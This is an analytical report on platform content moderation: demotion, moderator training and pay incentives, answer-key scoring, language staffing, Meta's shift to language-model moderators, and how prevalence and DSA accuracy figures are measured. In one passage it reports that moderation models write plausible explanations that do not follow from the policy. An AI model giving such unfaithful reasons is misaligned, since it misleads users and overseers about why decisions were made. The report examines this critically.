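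Results also depend on what researchers ask. People rarely change parties within a few weeks, but they may change their minds about a criminal investigation in the news. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on general measures of well-being. Its authors recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead. Such questions are more sensitive, but people's answers about a tweet they have just read are a poor guide to their politics a month later.

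The problems with these experiments depend on who controls the feed. Meta can change feeds on phones as well as computers and observe everything users do on its platforms, but it also decides what else changes during the experiment. Researchers who use a browser extension choose their own changes, but they must apply them to whatever feed the platform sends. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have altered its algorithm during their study without their knowledge. The Bluesky researchers largely avoided this problem by writing the ranking formulas themselves, but this meant studying a smaller and more left-leaning platform.

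### Views before removal

These experiments show that ranking can greatly reduce exposure to a type of post without removing any, which matters because moderation is often slow. If the neighbour's screenshot gets 1,000 views an hour and waits ten hours for a moderator, it has already had 10,000 views by the time it is removed. However, none of the experiments measured how many people saw a rule-breaking post before the platform removed it.

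One of Facebook's emergency measures, "proportional demotion", reduced the views a post received while awaiting review. Facebook cut the post's distribution by a percentage equal to its classifier's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement to violence. With a score of 0.86, the screenshot would lose 86 per cent of its views and get only 1,400 before review. Internal messages suggested that the measure was very effective, according to Jackson, but to reach most of the harmful content, Facebook had to demote posts its classifiers were unsure about. If the scores were calibrated, 70 per cent of posts scoring 0.30 would break no rule, yet each would lose 30 per cent of its audience. Executives hesitated but gradually accepted this. Facebook dropped the measure in early December 2020 and brought it back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

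Ranking also affects who sees harmful posts, and an average such as prevalence can hide differences between users. In the 2020 data, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. But 23 per cent of users received nearly 80 per cent of the content from these sources, about 13 times as much per person as everyone else. If rule-breaking posts are similarly concentrated, a platform could report low prevalence while some of its users see violations every day.

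Demotion works only if the platform can tell which posts or sources to demote. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues used fact-checkers' verdicts to identify untrustworthy sources. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that their intervention "is no longer possible" there.

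## How does moderator training shape what the AI enforces?

Demotion and removal both rely on classifiers, and classifiers learn from moderators' labels. Moderators learn in training how to label awkward cases, so a trainer can alter what the AI enforces without changing the published rules or the thresholds.

Suppose the training material does not cover people who repeat an insult to complain about it, as in the neighbour's screenshot, and half the moderators label such posts as hate speech. A calibrated classifier trained on their labels scores the posts at about 0.5. Under the thresholds in TSPA's example, which start human review at 0.8 and automatic removal at 0.99, the platform leaves them up. A trainer then adds a slide telling moderators that repeating the insult always breaks the rule. If they all follow it, and engineers retrain the classifier on the new labels, the scores move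 close to 1 and the platform removes the posts without human review. A slide with the opposite instruction would move the scores close to 0.

### What moderators learn

Meta's reviewers spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor, according to Meta's *How review teams are trained*. They then practise on a copy of the review software and get a report on where they apply the policies accurately and where they need more practice. Coaching, refresher sessions and policy updates continue after they start work. The software also influences their decisions by highlighting slurs and dangerous organisations, based on the region where the review takes place, and by explaining how certain words should affect a decision. A moderator may overlook a slur that the software does not highlight.

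Moderators in Kenya said the images and videos they saw in training were tame compared with what they saw on the job, according to a press report reposted by Today in the Markets. They also learned in training to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video and scroll rapidly through the rest, stopping at anything that looked like a problem. Their target was an average of 55 seconds per item. For a three-minute video, that left 25 seconds to skim the middle two and a half minutes and decide, unless they saved time on other items. If a moderator misses a violation in the middle, the platform records the whole video as acceptable, and engineers may train a classifier on that label.

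### Scoring moderators against an answer key

Platforms check moderators' work by comparing it with the decisions of reviewers they trust more. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed 13 current and former moderators who reviewed TikTok videos in Turkey for the contractor Telus Digital. Their accuracy was measured against a separate team's decisions, and moderators said it had to be at least 94 per cent, according to *TikTok workers sue employer over 'union-busting' firings* (2025).

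Pinterest has a more formal answer key, which Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*. Highly trained specialists label a "golden set" of examples, including many rare and borderline ones. Pinterest treats their labels as correct when it tests moderators and language models.

This kind of score measures agreement with the specialists' answer key. Suppose the specialists label 100 test posts and misapply the rule to seven of them. A moderator who judges every post correctly scores 93 per cent, below the 94 per cent minimum, while one who has learned the specialists' mistakes scores 100 per cent. A classifier trained on the second moderator's labels and tested against the same key can also get a perfect score.

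Pinterest also measures whether moderators agree with each other. If they do, but often disagree with the specialists' answer key, they probably share a misunderstanding, and the company can retrain them all on that point. If they disagree with each other, the policy may be unclear or the training ineffective. These checks can find a mistake that the moderators share, but someone has to review the key itself to find one that the specialists made too.

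Simple agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare, so Pinterest uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two moderators review the same 1,000 posts. Each removes 25, but only 15 of the removed posts are the same. They agree on 98 per cent of all posts, mainly because both leave 965 alone. Two people who each removed 25 posts at random would agree on about 95 per cent, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.59.

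In 2019 a group of outside academics reviewed the design of Facebook's method for auditing its reviewers and concluded that it was sound, "if executed as described", according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). That condition matters because a well-designed audit does not guarantee that the auditors apply the rules correctly.

### When new training changes the statistics

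Training also affects the figures that platforms publish. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta wrote that prevalence "appeared to increase" because the company had improved reviewer training and review workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples.

Meta had given similar explanations before. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for labellers, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed several rises largely to training and workflows. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) explained the next changes differently.

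| Period | Change in measured prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | Violent content up on Facebook | Better training for labellers |
| April–June 2025 | Nudity up on Instagram | Better measurement |
| July–September 2025 | Nudity and violent content up on both platforms, bullying up on Facebook | Largely reviewer training and workflows |
| October–December 2025 | Nudity up on Instagram | Reviewer training and workflows |
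| October–December 2025 | Violent content down on Facebook | Adjusted detection technology |
| January–June 2026 | Nudity down on Facebook | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement |
| January–June 2026 | Violent content up on both platforms | Real-world events |

Meta's explanation for the Instagram rise is plausible. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for how labelling mistakes affect prevalence:

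measured prevalence = (recall × true prevalence) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence))

Recall here is the share of rule-breaking views that the labellers recognise, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable views that they mark as violations.

The midpoint of Meta's range rose from 0.065 to 0.10 per cent. One possibility is that true prevalence was 0.10 per cent all along, and the old labellers recognised only 65 per cent of the violations while the new ones recognised them all. Another is that true prevalence stayed at 0.065 per cent, the old labellers were right, and the new ones wrongly marked 3.5 of every 10,000 acceptable views as violations. Meta describes the new training as an improvement, which fits the first possibility better, but the published figures are consistent with both.

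If the first possibility is right, Instagram had been showing users about 50% more nudity than Meta had reported. Meta wrote of the similar rise in spring 2025 that there was "no actual increase" in views of the violating content. That is reassuring about the trend, but it would mean the earlier reported figure was too low.

New training can also change what users see. If the moderators who remove posts take the same course as those who label the samples, they may remove more posts. True prevalence may then fall while measured prevalence rises. Meta expected something like this in 2024, when it wrote that its improved ability to identify violent content should help reduce prevalence in future.

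Facebook's figures for violent content are hard to compare over time because labellers' training changed between measurements. The figure doubled from about 0.09 per cent in early 2025 to 0.19–0.20 per cent by the third quarter. If Meta's explanations are right, users really saw more violence in the second quarter, because the company was trying to make fewer mistaken removals, while in the third quarter labellers mostly recognised more of what was already there. Meta did not say how much each contributed to the doubling. The figure then fell to 0.15–0.16 per cent before rising to 0.20–0.21 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

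A company can separate the two effects by having newly trained labellers relabel an old sample. If they had relabelled Instagram's previous sample, a result of 0.10 per cent would have meant that the rise came entirely from labelling, while 0.065 per cent would have meant that users really were seeing more nudity. When a policy changes at Pinterest, specialists relabel the golden set under the new guidelines and count how many items switch between violating and non-violating. Dobi and colleagues also relabel old samples periodically to compare prevalence over the years.

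Meta acknowledges in *Getting better at measurement* that changes to its policies, processes or methods "inherently change the metrics", and promises to adjust earlier figures when feasible. But its summary of the late-2025 rise gives the old labellers' figure and the new labellers' figure without a relabelled one for comparison.

Meta's explanations also deserve some caution because, in the table, it attributes four sets of rises mainly to better labelling and both falls to better enforcement. Better training could also lower a measurement by teaching labellers not to mark acceptable posts. The fall in Facebook nudity in 2026 may partly reflect Meta's planned use of AI tools to measure prevalence, but Meta credited only enforcement. Its estimates of precision have the same weakness, because Meta's *Precision* describes a method that relies on people labelling samples.

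### Speed, targets and bonuses

Facebook has long maintained that its reviewers aim for accuracy rather than volume. Facebook (2018) wrote that they had no quotas for completed reports and that their pay did not depend on how many they completed. But moderators who worked for its contractor Sama in Kenya describe strict time targets. Sonia Kgomo, who spent two years there, wrote in the Guardian article *I was a content moderator for Facebook* (archived by News Sniffer) that the company "measured our success in seconds". Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* gives a limit of 50 seconds per item.

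Both descriptions could be technically correct, since Facebook denied setting a quota of reports and Sama set a time target. But a moderator who has to average 55 seconds per item must finish about 65 an hour, so in practice the time target works much like a quota. The accounts from Sama also describe past conditions, as the company announced the closure of its moderation centre in Nairobi in January 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*.

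For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former workers at Sama and Teleperformance use European data protection law to request their employment records. Teleperformance moderates for companies including TikTok and Meta. Four workers obtained contracts or similar documents. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly gross salary for meeting targets, but the contracts did not specify the targets. The workers said that their employers monitored them continuously but never showed them their scores or explained how the scores were calculated. They also struggled to balance speed and accuracy, because choosing the wrong label damaged their performance records.

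Five people are too few to represent the industry, but workers elsewhere in Kenya describe similar incentives. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) includes testimony that accuracy and speed scores affected bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. Aman, a moderator from the Tigray region of Ethiopia, had to judge posts about the war there. Hate speech and news reporting were often hard to tell apart, but he had to make quick yes-or-no decisions. He said the ambiguous posts lowered moderators' scores and bonuses.

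These incentives can affect the labels. A moderator may think the neighbour's screenshot is acceptable but expect the quality team to want it removed. If a fifth of the moderator's pay depends on the score, removing it is the safer choice. The platform then records the moderator's guess about the quality team's view as an independent judgement. Moderators are the people best placed to notice the quality team's mistakes, but they have a financial reason to copy them.

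Job insecurity makes it harder to report such mistakes. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* describes a tool that lets reviewers give feedback on policies. But one worker in Tighanimine and colleagues' research said that raising concerns had no influence and risked dismissal. Sama had renewed one worker's contract for only a week.

Fatigue and distress may also affect decisions. The TikTok moderators in Turkey worked shifts of eight to nine hours, some overnight. They said they had to use their breaks to see a psychologist, though Telus told TBIJ it offered unlimited wellness breaks. In a separate article on moderators' mental health, TBIJ (2025) reports that many felt numb to disturbing images after a while. A numb moderator might let more graphic violence through, but the interviews did not test this.

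Lawsuits have drawn attention to these conditions without establishing how they affect accuracy. A group of 185 moderators sued Meta and its contractors in Kenya, alleging lower pay than colleagues in Europe and the United States and a lack of proper medical cover, according to The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Fifteen workers in Turkey sued Telus, alleging that it fired them for trying to unionise. Telus said it dismissed them for misconduct or poor performance, or because it was cutting staff.

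Contractors' own accuracy figures do not settle the question either. TELUS Digital's *Strengthening a global social media giant's brand reputation*, a marketing page, advertises an average accuracy of 89 per cent for an unnamed short-video company. This figure probably measures something different from the 94 per cent minimum in Turkey, because otherwise the average moderator would fail. Neither figure comes with a description of the test posts.

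### Which languages have moderators

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to disclose how many moderators they have for each language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares these numbers with estimates of how much people post in each language on YouTube, TikTok, X, Snapchat, LinkedIn and Meta's platforms. On the smaller platforms, millions of people in the EU use a national language that has no moderators.

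The differences were especially large on X, where Spanish and Arabic each had 7 per cent as many moderators per post as English, and Portuguese had 9 per cent, according to The Media Leader. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although users posted 78 times as much in Italian. YouTube gave most languages proportionately more moderators than English, so a large platform can avoid this pattern.

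The effects of low staffing also vary by language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* modelled how much hate speech Twitter's reported 2023 moderation staff could review if three people reviewed each tweet and each person reviewed 100 tweets an hour. Moderators would have seen about 25 per cent of hateful tweets in German but only about 1 per cent in Spanish.

In a small team, each moderator's mistakes also affect a larger share of the labels. If one of 200 English-speaking moderators misunderstands a rule, the mistake affects about 0.5 per cent of the English labels, but in a language with two moderators it affects half. The only colleague who could notice it may be too busy to check.

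The label a moderator gives a post can depend on whether they read it in the original language or in translation. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which people read objectionable and neutral posts in the original Mandarin and in English translation, and judged whether the posts broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers. Facebook wrote in 2018 that it did not expect its reviewers to rely on Google Translate and that it reviewed posts in over 50 languages. The survey cannot show how often Facebook's moderators use translations.

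Several studies examine languages for which developers have little training data. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, company representatives and others about moderation in Maghrebi Arabic dialects, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. According to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*, a separate report on Tamil drew on 147 survey responses and 17 interviews, and its findings include ways of getting around moderation. Labellers need to know the current workarounds to recognise them.

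More data would not solve the whole problem. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that developers designed their models and text-processing methods around English. These methods work poorly for languages with complex word forms and for posts that mix languages. Even if better-trained moderators labeled such posts correctly, the classifier might be unable to learn from them.

Prevalence figures may not reveal these failures. Meta labels its prevalence samples in multiple languages and is confident they give a representative global estimate, but it enforces its rules in many more languages than it samples. If a classifier worked badly in a language outside the sample, the published figure would not change.

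### Consistency and disagreement

Platforms have good reasons to train all their moderators the same way. Meta writes that, in theory, two reviewers who see the same post should always make the same decision. Without common training, the decision depends on who reviews the post. If 70 per cent of moderators would remove a post, two moderators chosen at random would disagree about it 42 per cent of the time, and the outcome of an appeal would depend largely on chance.

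Uniform training also makes moderators' mistakes easier to correct. A company can fix a shared mistake by changing one guideline, but it may have to retrain moderators individually if their mistakes differ. The disadvantage is that a classifier learns a shared mistake very reliably, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels.

For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 moderation professionals, from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. The participants agreed that good moderation should be consistent but also take account of context. Moderators often have only seconds for each decision and must memorise complicated policies that change frequently, so they have little time to consider context.

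When labellers still disagree, platforms often use a majority vote. If each labeller has an 80 per cent chance of being right and errs independently, a majority of three will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Pinterest found a similar benefit on adult content, where the majority vote of three non-expert moderators had recall 4.0 percentage points higher and a false-positive rate 2.8 points lower than a single moderator. But Pinterest measured this against its specialists' labels, so the test could not detect errors that the majority and the specialists shared.

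By the same arithmetic, majority voting tends to discard what only a minority of labellers notice. Suppose only 20 per cent of labellers recognise a coded insult. A randomly chosen labeller will mark it as a violation 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three labellers about 10 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among five about 6 per cent. Adding labellers makes the label more consistent but makes the insult less likely to be marked as a violation. If the classifier learns only from the final label, it can't distinguish a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one.

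Older studies showed that the choice of labellers changes what counts as toxic. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that labellers with more racist beliefs, as measured by a survey, tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in posts written in African American English.

Labels depend on the instructions labellers receive as well as on their beliefs. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues told some labellers that a tweet was probably in African American English. Those labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive than labellers who saw the same tweet without that information. Brief guidance therefore changed the labels that a classifier would learn from.

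*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam et al., 2022) proposes a way to preserve disagreements between labellers. Its model predicts how each labeller would judge a post. A platform can then choose a "jury", for example with more members of the group that a comment targets, and use the jury's predicted verdict. When moderation practitioners chose juries, their choices changed 14 per cent of the model's decisions. The method requires someone to choose openly whose judgement counts, whereas under an ordinary majority vote this depends on whom the contractor happened to hire. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta is now reducing its use of those contractors in favour of AI.

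## Who teaches and checks the AI when it replaces moderators?

The large language models that are replacing many of Meta's outside moderators can work from a written rule instead of thousands of labeled examples. People still have to write the rule, choose the model and check its decisions, but a much smaller group can do this work.

### Policy text as instructions

Meta researchers Liu, Lu and colleagues describe how this works in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), though they tested small models from the openly available Qwen family, not Meta's live system. The prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the post. The model writes out its reasoning, decides whether the post breaks the policy, and gives a probability for that decision.

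For the neighbour's screenshot, the policy team could add one sentence to the prompt: "Quoting an insult to complain about it is allowed." Palla and colleagues point out that such a change needs no retraining. The added sentence, even if badly worded, can therefore affect every new post as soon as the company starts using the new prompt.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) argues that the policy text doesn't fully control the model. A language model's earlier training has already shaped what it treats as hateful, and it may fall back on that training where the policy is vague. Choosing a model is therefore partly a policy decision, even if engineers make it by comparing prices.

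Someone also has to choose what information the model is given besides the post. The sample prompt in Liu and colleagues' paper includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. These details help identify an impersonator, but they could also affect how the model classifies an insult.

| Choice | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule means | Moderators' labels | Policy text, plus the model's earlier training |
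| Awkward cases | Moderators' guidelines and training | Sentences and examples in the prompt |
| Changing a rule | New labels and retraining | A new prompt |
| How strict to be | Threshold | Threshold, wording and layout of the prompt |

### What happens to the threshold

A company can still set a threshold on the model's probability, but moving it may have little effect. The model usually reaches a conclusion in its written reasoning before it gives its answer, so the probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. If almost every post scores below 0.01 or above 0.99, a threshold of 0.5 removes nearly the same posts as one of 0.95.

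One of the two remedies Liu and colleagues tried was to run the model several times on the same post and average the results. If three out of four runs classify a post as breaking the rule, it scores about 0.75. On one task, this raised recall by up to five percentage points at a precision of 90 per cent, with little benefit beyond four runs.

The other remedy was to change the prompt's layout so that the model gave a first decision, answered narrower questions about the evidence, such as whether the post contained a link, and then gave a final decision. On another task, this raised recall at 90 per cent precision from 5 to 59 per cent. A manager who demanded 90 per cent precision would therefore have got either a nearly useless system or a moderately good one, depending on the layout.

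A company can also ask the AI for a yes or no answer without setting a threshold. The wording of the instruction then determines how strict the system is. "Remove posts that may insult a group" will probably remove more than "remove posts that clearly insult a group", but neither instruction specifies how many wrongful removals the company will accept for each extra violation caught. Staff can only find out how many each version produces by testing it on labelled posts.

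Language models also make review cheaper, so more posts are worth reviewing. In one of Yadav's settings, only posts with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 were worth reviewing. Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model cut Pinterest's cost per label by about 95 per cent. If reviews became that much cheaper, Yadav's range would widen to between 0.005 and 0.975. This assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes, but both language models and people do.

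### Meta's replacement of reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would switch to them only where they consistently performed better than its existing methods. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests, they:

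- found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught
- reduced user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 per cent
- caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes.

Before deployment, Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires it to meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", which the company did not publish. People still make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account and on reports to the police. Meta also says that people will handle the most nuanced cases, but the system first has to identify them. A model whose scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1 flags few cases as uncertain.

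In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human reviewers. Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes the report. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the takeover of the first half to 2025, which would put it before the March announcement. These shares cover only work that people used to do, and Meta's software was already making most removals without them.

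The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the aim was better quality. Some employees thought the change was too fast. They said the models removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

More employees spoke to the Guardian in November. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff also said the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may be inclined to see the worst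 in the new system, but they are also well placed to notice mistakes that don't show up in an average.

Meta had already increased its reliance on automation in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly reduced its moderation workforce. The digital rights group EFF (2026) considers that period a step backwards for transparency and for users' ability to challenge decisions. It accepts that automation can spare moderators from disturbing material, but notes that the people who train the models may have to view it instead.

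### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta told the Guardian that, on average, its new systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 per cent more violations. It did not say what counts as a mistake, and the definition matters. Suppose a set of posts contains 1,500 violations. Human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, and miss the other 600 violations. The models find 10 per cent more, or 990.

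| What "13 per cent fewer mistakes" refers to | Wrongful removals by people | Wrongful removals by models |
|---|---|---|
| The number of wrongful removals | 100 | 87 |
| The share of removals that are wrong | 100 | 94 |
| Wrongful removals and missed violations combined | 100 | 99 |

Meta's wording fits the first two meanings better. Under the third, nearly all the improvement would come from catching more violations, and wrongful removals would barely fall.

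The number of mistakes also depends on how many posts the models review. If they make mistakes 13 per cent less often than people but review twice as many posts, they will make 74 per cent more mistakes in total.

Models can also make fewer mistakes than people on average but more in some languages. Suppose that 90 per cent of the test posts are in widely used languages, where the models make 20 per cent fewer mistakes than people, and the rest are in other languages, where the models make 50 per cent more. If people make mistakes equally often in both groups, the models make 13 per cent fewer overall. Meta's figure and the employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate. To check, outsiders would need separate results for each language and the number of posts tested.

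They would also need separate results for each rule. Meta's March figure for sexual solicitation was over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. If that test is part of the later average, the improvement on everything else must be below 13 per cent.

The comparison also depends on which people the models beat. A contractor who has 50 seconds per item is easier to beat than a specialist with time to think. And if the models learned from the same experts who decided the correct answers for the test posts, they had an advantage over reviewers who did not.

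Meta's published precision figures cannot settle the dispute because they cover all removals, whether a language model, an older classifier or a person made the decision. Meta put precision at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. It says the figures were about 91 and 92 per cent by the end of June 2026, an encouraging rise for Instagram.

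### Where new labels come from

Meta's language models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) says that Muse Spark also learned from moderators' decisions, and that Meta will lose this source of training material as it employs fewer moderators. Old decisions become less useful as slang and evasion tactics change.

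However, a company may need far fewer labels than it used to. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer instead of training it to copy labelled examples. With a few hundred examples, this method often matched or beat the copying method with tens of thousands. On one task, training on 61 examples for which the model's answers had varied worked about as well as training on all 677.

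This gives a few experts much more influence. Liu and colleagues explain that policy staff first label a few hundred posts to define the correct answers, then spend about two months training expert reviewers. Those reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, often after several rounds of correction. If a model is trained on only 61 examples, each is 1.6 per cent of its training data, and 61 examples cannot cover the slang of dozens of languages.

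The method for choosing those examples also has a drawback, because it leaves out posts that the model always gets wrong. Some of these may be mislabeled, but others may be cases where the company's rule differs from what the model learned earlier, which is where the model most needs correcting.

Language models can also help train other models. In some of Liu and colleagues' tests, a second language model graded the first one's reasoning against a list of criteria, and the grade formed part of the first model's reward. In what looks like the hardest comparison they report in detail, adding this grade and a reward for reasoning of suitable length raised one small model's precision from 43 to 54 per cent and its recall from 58 to 71 per cent, though the margins of error overlap. Almost half the posts it flagged were still acceptable.

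### When models also measure prevalence

Meta said in March 2026 that AI will help estimate the prevalence of violations as well as enforce the rules. If the model that measures violations resembles the one that removes them, the estimate can be badly misleading.

Suppose 1,000 of every million views would go to hate speech if the platform removed nothing. Of these, 700 would go to plain insults and 300 to coded insults, which the model does not recognise. The model removes all the plain insults. If it then labels a sample of the remaining views, it finds no hate speech, so the measured prevalence is zero, although the true figure is about 0.03 per cent. Human labellers who recognised two-thirds of the coded insults would report about 0.02 per cent.

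The same problem would affect precision if Meta used the model to audit its own removals. Whatever led the model to remove a post wrongly would tend to make it approve the removal too. Using Gemini to moderate and Muse Spark to check, or the reverse, would help only where their mistakes differ. If both learned from the same reviewers' decisions, they might share many mistakes. Human labellers and moderators can share mistakes too, but they do not all make the same ones.

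Meta credited language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook in early 2026, but did not say in its overview whether models had also labelled the samples used to measure that fall. If they had, some of the fall could come from violations that models missed in both enforcement and measurement.

Pinterest already measures prevalence with a language model. According to Dobi and colleagues, its safeguards include keeping this model separate from the models that enforce the rules and never using its labels to act against a post. The model's mistakes therefore distort only the prevalence statistic. At Meta, however, language models are taking over the moderation decisions themselves.

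Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample to people, whose labels show how often the model misses violations or marks acceptable posts. The company can then correct its estimate by rearranging the formula for how labelling mistakes affect prevalence:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If measured prevalence is 0.19 per cent, the model's false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent and its recall is 90 per cent, true prevalence is about 0.10 per cent. Pinterest normally reports the measured figure and corrects it only when the model's errors become large enough to matter.

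This check still takes a lot of human work. If one view in 1,000 shows a violation, people must label about 100,000 randomly chosen views to find 100 violations and estimate how many the model misses. Pinterest reduces the labeling by sampling more heavily from posts that its classifiers score as risky, which makes violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. It then adjusts the estimate to account for the uneven sampling.

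When measured prevalence changes sharply, Pinterest runs the model again and asks specialists to check the violations that affected the estimate most. This can expose false alarms, but only the human labels on the random sample can reveal violations that the model missed. Changing the model is another risk, because Pinterest found that recall differed by more than ten percentage points between models. If recall fell from 90 to 80 per cent, measured prevalence could fall by up to about a ninth without any change in what users saw.

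### The Oversight Board's research

The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded within days of Meta's March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

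The co-chairs also hoped that language models would give users better explanations of decisions, but Liu and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution. When they rewarded a model only for correct decisions, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. In other tests, the model wrote plausible reasons to support the expected answer, even when those reasons did not follow from the policy. A user could receive a convincing explanation that had little to do with why the platform removed the post.

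In October the Oversight Board began research on how companies can use language models for moderation while respecting human rights. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says the research will draw on "early, confidential access" to the deployment of Meta's new system. The Board also asked the public how the models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a post to a person, and how to audit them. It has not yet published its findings, and confidentiality may limit how much of Meta's evidence it can include.

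## What do platforms disclose, and what do the figures mean?

The Oversight Board has confidential access to some of Meta's evidence, but everyone else has to rely on what platforms publish. In the EU, the DSA determines much of that. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and LinkedIn.

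### What the DSA requires

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to describe how and why they use automation in moderation, and with which safeguards. They must also give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated systems. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report every six months and to break down the accuracy figures by each of the EU's 24 official languages. These platforms must also state how many people moderate in each language, their qualifications, and the training and support they get.

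Platforms used to choose their own formats for transparency reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template. The largest platforms first had to use it in their reports on the second half of 2025. Those reports came out in February 2026, and most of the large social media platforms published another round in August, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

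The template requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of automated system, and to explain how they calculated the figures. Platforms must also estimate how much rule-breaking content users see, for example as a share of all views. Another field requires a "qualitative description of the parameters set" for these systems. A removal threshold is one such parameter, but a platform can fill in the field without giving a number.

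The template made some platforms publish figures they had not published in this form before. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, presented YouTube's "violative view rate" as a good indication of how well its automated systems protect users. The rate measures the prevalence of violating content, and it rose from 0.10–0.12 per cent of views in the first quarter to 0.14–0.15 per cent in the second. It does not reflect wrongful removals, so YouTube could lower it by deleting every doubtful video.

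### The platforms' own scores

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the overall figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The last column below, calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, gives the share of tested items that must have broken the rules if a platform measured all three on the same items.

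| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |
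| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | About 59% |

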